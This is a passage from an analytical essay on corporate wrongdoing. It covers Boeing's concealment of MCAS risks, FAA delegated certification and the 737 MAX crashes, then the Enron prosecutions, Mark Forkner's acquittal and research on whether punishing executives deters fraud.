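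Boeing did not keep to the agreement. In June 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had still not resolved all the problems, including how it traced the root causes of violations. The inspector general also reported, as quoted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* (2020), that the FAA took formal action in November 2018 over "undue pressure" on Boeing's delegated staff. In 2019 the Air Force twice halted deliveries of a Boeing tanker because of debris in the aircraft, and in 2020 Boeing found debris in the fuel tanks of dozens of undelivered MAX jets.

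In February 2021, after the five years ended, the FAA (2021) collected $5.4 million of the possible $24 million. An FAA lawyer wrote that Boeing had fallen short on half of the 10 terms still pending and had "regressed" in some cases, according to The Day's *FAA fines Boeing $5.4 million* (2021). The FAA also faulted managers who had not given its rules enough priority. Boeing said the penalties fairly resolved the matter and took account of its continuing improvements, according to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $6.61 million in FAA Penalties* (2021). Three months later, Boeing agreed to pay at least $17 million more, partly for installing unapproved sensors on 759 of its 737s, according to the FAA's *Boeing to Pay at Least $17 Million to Settle Enforcement Cases* (2021).

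Boeing also had a warning about its safety analysis. In January 2013 regulators grounded Boeing's new 787 after batteries caught fire on two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, concluded that Boeing had failed to consider the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed the omission. The board published this finding in November 2014, more than two years before the FAA certified the MAX.

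The procurement penalties punished corruption and had little to do with how Boeing designed aircraft. The 2015 settlement is more relevant to the MAX because it dealt with certification, although FlightGlobal notes that it did not involve that aircraft. Misleading the FAA about MCAS, the offence prosecutors later charged, was a fraud about safety, so fear of punishment might have prevented it, even if it could not have corrected an honest design error.

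### Why the MAX needed MCAS

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320, the 737's rival, with new engines expected to use up to 15% less fuel. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees the next month that Boeing would probably not put new engines on the 737. He preferred to design a new aircraft by the end of the decade.

American Airlines led Boeing to change that plan. American had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, but in spring 2011 its chief executive told Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. In July American ordered 260 jets from Airbus, along with 100 current-model 737s and 100 of a re-engined 737 that Boeing had not yet formally launched. One analyst estimated that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion to develop, and that putting new engines on the 737 would cost about $3 billion.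 Boeing launched the re-engined jet that August with commitments for 496 planes.

The 737 sits low to the ground, and the new engines were too big to hang where the old ones had. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, and lengthened the nose gear by about 8 inches. This changed the aerodynamics, so that in some conditions the nose tended to rise too far, which can cause a stall, a loss of lift from the wings. Boeing added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s, as the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains.

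MCAS relied on a sensor on the side of the fuselage that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When the angle was too high, the software moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

Boeing first developed MCAS for high speeds. In March 2016 Boeing needed to improve how the MAX behaved near a stall at low speed to meet the FAA's requirements, so Leverkuhn and Teal, who led the MAX programme, approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speeds. Air presses less hard on the tail of a slow aircraft, so lowering the nose takes a larger stabilizer movement. Aircraft fly slowly just after take-off, when they have little height to recover from a mistake. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if part of the system failed.

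The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one. If that sensor reads 20 degrees too high during a normal climb, MCAS moves the stabilizer and the nose drops. The pilot moves the stabilizer back, but the sensor still reads too high, so MCAS moves it again. If each of the pilot's corrections falls a little short, the stabilizer ends up far out of position and the pilot can no longer hold the nose up. The crew can stop the cycle by cutting power to the stabilizer, as a Lion Air crew did the day before the first crash, but they have to recognize the problem first.

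### What Boeing knew about the danger

Boeing had evidence that pilots could take too long to recognize that MCAS had activated without cause. In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot needed more than 10 seconds to respond to such an activation and described the result as "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will react within four seconds. At least six internal Boeing documents written between 2015 and 2018 included the test result. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing gave the result to the FAA, airlines or pilots, and Boeing replied that it had no obligation to do so.

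Boeing employees raised both of MCAS's main weaknesses. In 2015 one asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, another worried about faulty sensor readings, and an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, but conceded that pilots fighting the system could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". A mistrim is a stabilizer out of position, and both crashes involved one.

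Teal told House staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. "[N]one of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he said. If his account is accurate, he could not have weighed the system's main dangers against the chance of punishment, because he did not know about them.

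Boeing's concealment of a faulty warning is harder to explain as an honest mistake. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing complained to its supplier that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which left more than 80% of the fleet without it. Boeing blamed the supplier's software, which Boeing itself had tested and approved in 2015. It decided to delay a fix until 2020, and it drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. The manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as though it worked.

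The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, and it is uncertain whether a working alert would have saved either aircraft. But the alert was part of the design the FAA had approved, so Boeing had to deliver aircraft with a working alert. By the first crash, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft without one. The FAA had imposed no penalty for this by September 2020.

### The price of simulator training

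Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. The FAA has five levels of training for pilots who switch between versions of an aircraft. Level A requires only reading, and Level B allows lessons on a computer. Teal described Level B as a "design objective" of the MAX.

Simulator training costs airlines money because they have to take pilots off flights and book simulators. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose at least $200 million, and nearly $400 million if Southwest exercised every option. A $1 million discount would have taken about 7% to 8% of Boeing's profit on each MAX, which the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated at $12 million to $15 million.

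This goal affected the design and how Boeing described it. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computer-based airspeed indicator, like the 787's, so that pilots could check the normal readings. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might lead to simulator training. In June that year, employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, emphasizing a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

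Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots would not need simulator training, two years before the FAA decided. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved Level B training, with a computer course that it expected to take about two hours. Boeing then gave its technical pilots an award for helping develop the training. In March 2017 Forkner, the chief technical pilot, wrote that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulators. He also talked at least one airline out of using them, and boasted in December that he had saved the company "a sick amount" of money.

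Schedules added to the pressure. A clock in the managers' conference room counted down to milestones such as the first flight. Leverkuhn called it an "excitement generator" and said that the team also had to be thorough. Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options after the first flight. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one category of electronics testing to save money. Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory, warned in June 2018 that schedule pressure was harming quality. He told the House committee that when he suggested halting production, as the military would, the 737's general manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organization.

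By avoiding a rebate, Boeing stood to save $200 million to $400 million, far more than the $36 million at most that it could owe under the 2015 settlement. But the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020. If it had foreseen a loss of that size, saving $200 million would have been worthwhile only if the chance of disaster was below about 1%, and saving $400 million only if it was below about 2%. Simulator training would also have cost Boeing some sales, which raises both thresholds. Even so, the potential loss was large enough to deter a company that believed the risk was substantial. The people making these decisions probably thought the risk was tiny, or did not think about it.

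### Delegated certification

US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Under the current system, which dates from 2005, a manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees who check designs and test results against FAA rules. At Boeing these employees, called authorized representatives, acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

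Delegation is sound in principle because manufacturers understand their products better than a regulator can. Aviation authorities around the world use similar systems. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, so delegation is compatible with a good safety record.

The FAA is supposed to delegate routine work and review new or safety-critical features itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. It at first reserved the right to review MCAS but late in the process handed final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal's (2020) summary of the inspector general's findings.

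The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff for some 1,500 authorized representatives. Twenty-four of the staff were engineers, about one for every 62 representatives, and only six of those engineers were senior. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing FAA staff warned against further cuts to direct oversight. They argued that it "contradicts human nature" to expect that a company with a large financial incentive will always make the right finding.

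Information about MCAS failed to reach the FAA at several points. Four authorized representatives knew about the 10-second test and did not report it to the FAA. Another had agreed in 2013 to play down MCAS as a new function. The representative who raised concerns after the 2016 test flight did so with colleagues at Boeing, who discounted them, but not with the FAA. Not all of these omissions broke FAA rules, and penalties could not deter those that the rules permitted. Some representatives may also have feared for their jobs, since 39% of those who answered a Boeing survey in 2016 reported "undue pressure".

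The FAA's structure made this worse because its certification engineers assessed the aircraft's systems while a separate office, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, dealt with pilot training. On 30 March 2016, hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign that made MCAS more powerful, Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. Because the manual omitted MCAS, pilots flew the MAX without knowing that the system existed. The House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

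Two other investigations support this account. The inspector general concluded that Boeing had not reported "the scope and potential safety impacts" of its changes to MCAS (American Machinist, *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, 2020). The FAA itself commissioned the other investigation, by a panel of US and foreign aviation authorities (Joint Authorities Technical Review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019). The panel found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" (Shepardson and Freed, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, 2019). It also blamed the FAA's limited involvement and poor awareness of how MCAS worked (Polek, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019).

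Some critics blame the decision to certify the MAX as a version of the 737 instead of as a new aircraft. This limited the FAA's review to what had changed and let Boeing avoid some modern requirements. For example, the FAA exempted Boeing from installing on the MAX a system, common on new designs since 1982, that helps pilots prioritize simultaneous warnings. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department asked a range of experts whether certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have made it safer, and all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this conclusion was "utterly incorrect".

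The engineer has a point about the warning system, since both crews faced a confusing mass of alerts. But the choice of certificate cannot fully explain why the FAA missed the danger of MCAS, because MCAS was a change to the 737 and so fell within even the narrower review.

### Maintenance and pilots

The sensor on the Lion Air jet had come from Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida. After the crash, the FAA found that the company had failed to follow its own repair and record-keeping procedures for years, and revoked its certificate. The Indonesian mechanic who fitted the sensor supplied photographs as proof of the work, but accident investigators rejected them because they showed a different aircraft. According to the Indonesian accident report, as cited by the House committee, the captain of the previous flight did not mention the stabilizer's unexpected movement in the log.

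Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union banned it from 2007 to 2016. But both pilots of Flight 610 were experienced, with more than 5,100 and 4,200 hours on 737s. The captain of the Ethiopian flight had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, though he had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator. The first officer had only 207 hours on 737s. A whistleblower alleged that Ethiopian Airlines staff opened the aircraft's maintenance records the day after the crash, when they should have been sealed, but it is not known whether anyone altered them.

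Ethiopia's interim accident report found no known technical problems with the aircraft before the flight, so poor maintenance at Lion Air cannot explain both crashes. Both involved MCAS, which activated four times on the Ethiopian flight. Better-trained pilots might have recovered, but they would have been making up for a fault that Boeing could have removed. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that pilots must be able to handle emergencies but that aircraft should not contain "inadvertent traps".

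### Between the crashes

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing told pilots how to respond if a false sensor reading pushed the nose down. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Neither document named MCAS, although an early draft of the FAA's directive had mentioned it. Boeing described the system in a message to airlines on 10 November, after several had asked about it.

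In December Boeing told the FAA that it had not used simulators before certification to study how a combination of failures leading to MCAS activation would affect pilots. Boeing had also not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. By then the FAA already knew about the missing sensor alert.

That month the FAA estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the MAX fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, with a target date of 12 April 2019. The FAA repeatedly said it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

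The estimate of 15 crashes covered decades, and the fix was due in four months. If the crashes occurred at a steady rate over, say, 30 years, the chance of at least one in any four months would be about 15%. While the fleet was a tenth of its eventual size, the chance would be under 2%, and the new instructions to pilots might have seemed to reduce it further. But the MAX had already crashed once in its first 17 months of service, with far fewer aircraft flying than Boeing had on order. At that rate, the chance of another crash within four months was about 21%. One crash is too little evidence to establish a rate, but it was a reason to doubt the figure of under 2%.

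In January 2019 FAA engineers began their first detailed review of MCAS. They found that Boeing's information had been too unclear and incomplete for an independent reviewer to fully understand the system, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. Yet their draft report of 8 February concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations and that nothing required "corrective action". It did identify some of Boeing's assumptions that the FAA had accepted, such as how quickly pilots would react. The report was still with FAA managers when the second MAX crashed, and the agency never finished it.

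Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told House staff in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details of the risk estimate and could not recall discussing the MAX with Boeing between the crashes. Emails show that in January 2019 he arranged a call with a senior Boeing executive who wanted to talk about Lion Air, but it is unclear whether the call took place.

Boeing meanwhile continued to resist more training. On 30 January it told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual were still "valid" and that MCAS did not affect flight safety. It asked for Level A training on the system, which would only require pilots to read about it. On 1 March, nine days before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, the FAA replied that the revised software might not qualify for Level A and warned Boeing that it was "proceeding at risk".

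This is the clearest case of recurrence after exposure in either scandal. Enron's executives saw evidence of dishonesty at Valhalla and kept the traders because they were profitable. Boeing and the FAA had evidence of a dangerous fault and kept the MAX flying while they worked on a repair. Heavier penalties might have made Boeing more candid about MCAS or less eager to minimize training. It is less clear that they would have led Boeing to ground the aircraft, since a second crash was already the worst commercial outcome it could face. The FAA could have grounded the MAX without Boeing's consent, and it had no profit to protect.

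On 11 March, the day after the second crash, the FAA still had no plans to ground the MAX. It grounded the plane two days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. Boeing changed MCAS so that it used both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly. In January 2020 it recommended that MAX pilots train in a simulator.

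## Prosecuting individuals: the Enron trials and the one Boeing defendant

Prosecutors charged more than 30 people over Enron, and its former chief executive spent about 12 years in prison. They charged only one mid-level Boeing employee over the 737 MAX, and a jury acquitted him. Enron's executives left more evidence of what they knew, and several agreed to testify against the others.

### The Enron Task Force

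The Justice Department set up the Enron Task Force in January 2002, a month after the bankruptcy. The department said the task force included federal prosecutors and agents from the FBI and the Internal Revenue Service, and had considerable help from the SEC.

Prosecutors began with the people whose crimes were easiest to prove and offered them lighter sentences in exchange for testimony against their superiors. Michael Kopper, who had profited from Chewco, pleaded guilty in August 2002 and described Fastow's dealings. Prosecutors charged Fastow two months later. In 2003 they charged his wife, Lea, a former Enron employee, who later served a year for a tax offence. Fastow pleaded guilty in January 2004 to two counts of conspiracy, accepted a ten-year sentence and agreed to testify. Prosecutors charged Skilling the next month and Lay that July.

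Executives who cooperated with prosecutors received much lighter sentences. The judge gave Fastow six years instead of ten. David Delainey, the head of the retail business, received 30 months for insider trading. Timothy Despain, another former executive, received four years' probation and a $10,000 fine for conspiracy, according to the Justice Department (2006). But such deals give a witness facing prison a reason to say what prosecutors want to hear. Lay and Skilling's lawyers called Fastow a liar, but the jury also heard from Delainey and other executives who had not stolen from the company.

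By mid-2004 the Task Force had charged 31 people, 21 of them former Enron executives, and convicted 11, according to a government summary that the software company WorkFusion reproduces. The number of convictions later rose, but it also fell when judges threw out several.

One of those cases concerned power barges moored off Nigeria. Enron had sold a stake in them to Merrill Lynch, and prosecutors said it had secretly promised that the bank would get its money back, which made the sale a disguised loan. In November 2004 a jury convicted four Merrill bankers and an Enron finance executive, and acquitted an Enron accountant. Two years later the Fifth Circuit threw out the bankers' fraud convictions. The court did not accept that the Enron employees involved had cheated the company of their honest services, because they had been pursuing earnings targets that the company set.

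Prosecutors did worse in the broadband case. They charged seven executives, two of whom, Kenneth Rice and Kevin Hannon, pleaded guilty. The 2005 trial of the other five produced no convictions. At a second trial, a jury acquitted Michael Krautz and convicted Kevin Howard, but the judge set aside Howard's conviction. Joseph Hirko, the unit's former co-chief executive, pleaded guilty in 2008 to one count of wire fraud. He received 16 months in prison and forfeited $7 million, according to the Justice Department.

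Critics accused the Task Force of overreach. A blog post, *Remember when the Wall Street Journal characterized the Enron Task Force*, cites its failures in the broadband cases and the Fifth Circuit's remark about "serious frailties" in Skilling's conviction. The criticism has some merit, but the courts objected mainly to one legal theory, honest-services fraud, and left in place the central finding that Enron's leaders had deceived investors.

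### Lay and Skilling

The trial of Lay and Skilling took 56 days, and the jury reached its verdict on the sixth day of deliberations, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Former Enron Chief Executives Ken Lay, Jeff Skilling* (2006). The jury convicted Lay on all six counts. It convicted Skilling on 19 counts, including conspiracy, securities fraud, insider trading and lying to auditors, according to JURIST's *Enron ex-CEO's prison sentence reduced* (2013). It acquitted him on nine other counts of insider trading.

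Lay died on 5 July 2006, before he could appeal. Under the rule then in force in the Fifth Circuit, a conviction lapsed if the defendant died before the appeal was over, so Judge Sim Lake vacated the verdict that October. The government then had to file a civil suit to recover the proceeds of the fraud. According to the Justice Department, the suit sought Lay's Houston condominium, property linked to a family investment partnership, and a bank account holding just over $22,000.

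Judge Lake sentenced Skilling to 24 years. In 2009 the Fifth Circuit upheld the convictions but found that the judge had misapplied a sentencing guideline. Correcting the error could take up to nine years off the sentence, according to CBS News' *Ex-Enron CEO Skilling Resentenced To 14 Years*.

Skilling's appeal to the Supreme Court concerned a 1988 statute that makes it fraud to deprive someone of "the intangible right of honest services". Prosecutors had used it as one of three grounds for the conspiracy charge, arguing that Skilling had deprived Enron and its shareholders of his honest services by propping up the share price for his own benefit. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010) the Court held that the statute covers only bribes and kickbacks, because a broader reading would be too vague to tell people what was illegal. Prosecutors had never alleged that Skilling took a bribe. The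 Court also rejected his claim that hostile publicity had made a fair trial in Houston impossible.

The ruling did not free Skilling. The conspiracy charge also rested on securities fraud, and the Fifth Circuit decided that the honest-services theory had not affected his other convictions, according to Courthouse News.

The Supreme Court's 2010 ruling in Skilling v. United States made some later cases harder to bring. Fastow had admitted violating his duty of honest services to Enron's shareholders, a natural description of what an executive does when he secretly profits from deals in which he represents the company. Since the ruling, prosecutors have had to prove a bribe, a kickback or another kind of fraud, such as a scheme to cheat someone out of money.

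Skilling returned to Judge Lake's court in June 2013 with a deal. He gave up all further appeals, and in exchange prosecutors agreed to take about 20 more months off his sentence. Ending the appeals allowed prosecutors to distribute $41.8 million of his assets to victims, which the appeals had delayed. The new sentence was 168 months, or 14 years, at the bottom of a recommended range that went up to 210 months.

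### The case against Mark Forkner

A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021. His team was responsible for telling the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decided on pilot training, how the MAX differed from earlier 737s. According to the Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, prosecutors alleged that Forkner discovered an important change to MCAS in November 2016 and kept it from the FAA. The FAA then deleted every reference to MCAS from the report that airlines relied on for their manuals and training. The alleged victims were the airlines, which paid Boeing tens of millions of dollars without this information.

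Two of the six counts alleged fraud involving aircraft parts. The judge dismissed them before trial because MCAS is software and so did not meet the statute's definition of a "part", according to *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), a set of slides by Forkner's lawyers, Gerger Hennessy Martin. That left four counts of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

Forkner's trial in March 2022 lasted less than four days. The central issue was whether he had learned that MCAS could now activate at low speeds as well as high ones. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* describes the evidence.

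The prosecution's best document was a late-night exchange of messages in which Forkner told his deputy that MCAS had apparently activated at low speed in the simulator. "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," he wrote. The messages seemed to show that he had told regulators something false and knew it from then on. But the only defence witness, a senior Boeing test pilot, testified that Forkner had reported a simulator fault. The pilot said he had checked the fault himself and had it fixed, and that MCAS could not have activated in the conditions the simulator was reproducing.

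David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, gave more direct evidence. He testified that Forkner had phoned him after the simulator session to ask whether MCAS now worked at low speed, and that he had told Forkner it did. The defence pointed out that no email, text or memo recorded the call. It also had documents showing that Boeing's engineers kept sending Forkner's group an old description of MCAS that left out the change. Stacey Klein, Forkner's counterpart at the FAA, testified that he had lied, never disclosing the change and repeatedly telling her that pilots would never encounter the conditions that set off MCAS.

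Klein's evidence could show that what Forkner told her was wrong, but not that he knew it. The only evidence that he knew was Loffing's recollection and the ambiguous messages, and the jury acquitted him in less than two hours.

Koenig (2022) reported in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA* that many people in aviation regard Forkner as a scapegoat, and that his lawyers said Boeing and FAA officials had tried to avoid blame. Forkner wasn't an engineer, did not design MCAS and flew only simulators. An FAA test pilot prepared a presentation arguing that the indictment distracted from the engineering failure that caused the crashes, but the defence never needed it. A lawyer writing in the Volkov Law Group's *Boeing Technical Pilot Acquitted on Criminal Charges from 737 Max Safety Scandal* blamed prosecutors for pursuing a relatively mid-level employee while senior officers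 and directors escaped.

The prosecutors had the reasonable answer that deceiving a safety regulator is a serious offence even if an engineer made the worse mistake. Richard Reed, a former FAA safety engineer, called Forkner "a small tooth on a small cog" and agreed with his acquittal, but thought he was "certainly not innocent".

The scapegoat argument is persuasive about who caused the crashes, but less so as a case for charging someone more senior, because seniority isn't evidence of intent. Although Teal, the chief engineer, had approved the redesign, prosecutors would have needed to show that he knew somebody was misleading the FAA about it.

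The acquittal is also surprising given Boeing's admission a year earlier that two of its employees had deceived the FAA, though the two do not formally contradict each other. A company can admit to facts because it prefers a settlement to a trial, and its admission does not bind an employee, who can make prosecutors prove everything. Prosecutors never charged the second employee.

### What prosecutors have to prove

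To convict someone of fraud, US prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant meant to deceive. A mistake, even a careless one, is not fraud. Intent is difficult to prove in a large organization because several people may each hold only part of the necessary knowledge.

Suppose one engineer knows that a system has become more powerful. A second employee, who talks to the regulator, has only the old description. A third knows that the regulator's decision on training depends on that description, but does not know that it is out of date. Together they have all the knowledge needed for a fraud, but none of them has committed one. US courts have sometimes combined what several employees knew to hold a company responsible, but they do not do this to convict an individual.

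The MAX programme resembled this example. Leverkuhn and Teal knew about the redesign but did not deal with the officials who decided on training. Forkner dealt with those officials, but the jury wasn't sure that he knew about the redesign. Four of Boeing's authorized representatives knew about the 10-second simulator test, while Teal says he did not. Somebody may have known all of this and kept quiet, but investigators did not find proof.

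Divided knowledge can also protect managers who prefer not to ask. The law partly remedies this by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as a form of knowledge, and Judge Lake told the Enron jurors that they could do so. But prosecutors still need evidence that a manager suspected something and chose not to look, and a manager who was busy or trusted colleagues is not guilty.

Enron's executives had a similar defence, since lawyers and accountants had approved many of their deals. It worked less well for them, partly because of the cooperating witnesses. Kopper had enriched himself through Chewco, so prosecutors could use an obvious crime to pressure him. Nobody at Boeing appears to have stolen anything, and without a first guilty plea, prosecutors had no cooperating witness to give them evidence against Forkner's superiors, if any existed.

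Misleading investors is also easier to charge than an unsafe design. Prosecutors can compare the dated figures in a company's earnings statement with its internal accounts. If Skilling told investors that the retail business was thriving in the same week that his managers told him it was losing money, that would suggest a lie and a motive. An unsafe design results from hundreds of judgments by people who mostly expect it to work. The regulator may have approved it, experts will disagree about whether it was reasonable, and no general federal crime covers designing a dangerous aircraft. The charges against Forkner and Boeing therefore concerned what employees told the FAA, not the decision to let MCAS rely on one sensor.

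The only penalty US authorities imposed on a Boeing executive also concerned what investors were told. In September 2022 the SEC settled with Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive during both crashes, for $1 million (SEC, 2022). A month after the Lion Air crash, Muilenburg had edited and approved a press release that called the MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". An internal review had already found that MCAS was a safety issue, and Boeing was redesigning it. After the second crash, Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that there had been no "surprise or gap" in certification, despite information to the contrary.

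The SEC found that Muilenburg had been negligent, which does not require intent to deceive. Its order against Boeing likewise describes a failure to "exercise reasonable care", according to NYU Law's *The Boeing Company*. The standard of proof is also lower in civil cases, and because Muilenburg settled without admitting or denying the findings, the SEC did not have to prove them. But the sanction carried no prison term or criminal record. The press release came more than three months before the second crash, when an accurate one might have made airlines and passengers more cautious, but the settlement money went to investors.

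### What prison achieved

Prison can serve several purposes, and the Enron sentences served some much better than others.

The Enron prosecutions did little to prevent further fraud by the people convicted. Skilling went to prison in December 2006, more than five years after he resigned. By then Enron had collapsed and no public company was likely to hire him. Prison kept him from running another public company, but a ban on serving as a company officer could have done that at far lower cost. The same applies to Fastow.

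As retribution, the sentences were substantial but uneven. Skilling eventually received 14 years, while Fastow, who had taken tens of millions of dollars from deals with his own employer, received six. Prosecutors accepted that disparity to get Fastow's testimony. Lay's death left his victims with no conviction. In his research, Justin Hopkins of the University of Virginia disputes some people's belief that executives routinely escape with light punishment, according to UVA Darden. The families of those who died in the MAX crashes have seen no one go to prison.

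The remaining purpose is general deterrence, the one prosecutors claim most often. The Justice Department announced the Forkner indictment with a warning "to anyone contemplating criminally impeding a regulator's function". His acquittal may have reassured such people instead, because it showed that a case can fail even when prosecutors have messages in which the defendant says he lied.

### Whether punishing executives deters others

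The best evidence that imprisoning one person changes the behaviour of others comes from Finland. *The effect of prison sentences on financial crime* (American Economic Association, 2026), by Kristiina Huttunen, Martti Kaila and two co-authors, found that prison made fraud defendants less likely to reoffend and reduced misconduct among their colleagues. Finnish courts send only 11% of defendants in financial crime cases to prison, compared with 22% for drug crimes and 36% for property crimes.

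Finnish courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are stricter than others. The researchers used these differences to estimate the effect of prison, because judges imprison the worst offenders and simply comparing prisoners with people who avoided prison would mislead. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a strict judge imprisons 20 of every 100 defendants and a lenient judge imprisons 5. If 27 of the strict judge's defendants reoffend and 30 of the lenient judge's do, the 15 additional prison sentences prevented three people from reoffending. Prison would have cut the chance of reoffending by 3/15, or 20 percentage points, for defendants whose sentence depended on the judge. The researchers could compare the defendants' colleagues in the same way.

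An earlier version of the paper, *Financial Crime and Spillovers*, found that the effect on colleagues was statistically significant for fraud, which made up almost 60% of the cases. It attributes this to colleagues learning that prison is a real possibility and becoming more careful. This is much better evidence than a story about one famous trial. But most of the defendants did not head large companies, and the study compares going to prison with staying out of it, so it cannot show whether cutting Skilling's sentence by ten years weakened deterrence.

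Some evidence suggests the cut mattered little. Ugrin and Odom (2010), in *Exploring Sarbanes-Oxley's effect on attitudes, perceptions of norms, and intentions*, studied the threat of jail under the law Congress passed after Enron. They found that jail deterred people mainly through its economic consequences, such as a lost career, and that even a minimal term brought those consequences. This fits Nagin's argument that much of the loss comes with getting caught. However, the study measured what people said they intended to do, and they might act differently with a bonus at stake.

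*Potential Prison Time and Earnings Management* compares countries by the maximum sentence a director could face for a self-serving deal that nobody had disclosed or approved. Companies manipulated their earnings less where that sentence was longer, and the relationship was stronger where people had more confidence in the courts. A long sentence should matter more where people expect judges to impose it. But countries with severe penalties for directors may also have better auditors or more active shareholders, so the link may not be causal.

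In *The Effectiveness of White-Collar Crime Enforcement* (2021), Trung Nguyen tested whether weaker enforcement leads to more crime. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI moved agents from white-collar crime to counterterrorism. Nguyen used the size of the local Muslim population to estimate how far each area's FBI office had shifted, then compared areas to separate the effect of the shift from national trends. Nguyen found that white-collar enforcement fell more in the areas where the FBI's focus shifted most, and that wire fraud, insider trading and fraud within financial institutions then rose there.

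The finding supports deterrence, but the study cannot show whether detection or punishment mattered, because the FBI both discovers fraud and builds the cases that lead to punishment. The study also assumes that fraud would otherwise have followed the same trend in both kinds of area, which is open to doubt because large cities have more Muslims and more banks.

These results are more encouraging than the findings of the review by Simpson and colleagues, which found no consistent effect of punishment on corporate crime. None of them measures how the Enron convictions affected other executives. The United States does not collect the statistics needed for such a study. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the Texas Law Review, argues that corporate enforcement "plows forward blindly" as a result.

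### Prosecutions and pardons in 2025 and 2026

American prosecutors charge individuals far more often than companies. In the 2024 fiscal year, only 44 of 4,332 white-collar prosecutions were against corporations, according to TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that obtains case records from the Justice Department. Most of the individuals were not executives like Skilling. Prosecutors brought 428 new white-collar cases in June 2026, and about 13 of them (3%) were for securities fraud, according to TRAC's *White Collar Crime Prosecutions for June 2026* (2026).

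The number of white-collar prosecutions has been falling for years. Wiggins and Palma's *The white-collar defence lawyers with nothing to do* (2026) reported that prosecutors brought fewer white-collar cases in 2025 than in any year since at least 1986. They brought 2,008 in the six months to March 2026. At that rate, the year's total would be about half that of 20 years earlier, around the time of the Enron verdicts, according to The Economist's *There's never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026).

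The Justice Department's Fraud Section and the federal prosecutors in Manhattan are the most likely to handle a case like Enron's. They brought 51 financial fraud cases in 2025, compared with a ten-year average of 73 (Hinton and Huffman, 2026, *Trends in White-Collar Crime 2025*). Their securities and commodities cases fell from 20 in 2022 to 11. The Fraud Section unit that handles such cases had 45 prosecutors in earlier years, but by 2025 only 30 were working on traditional financial fraud.

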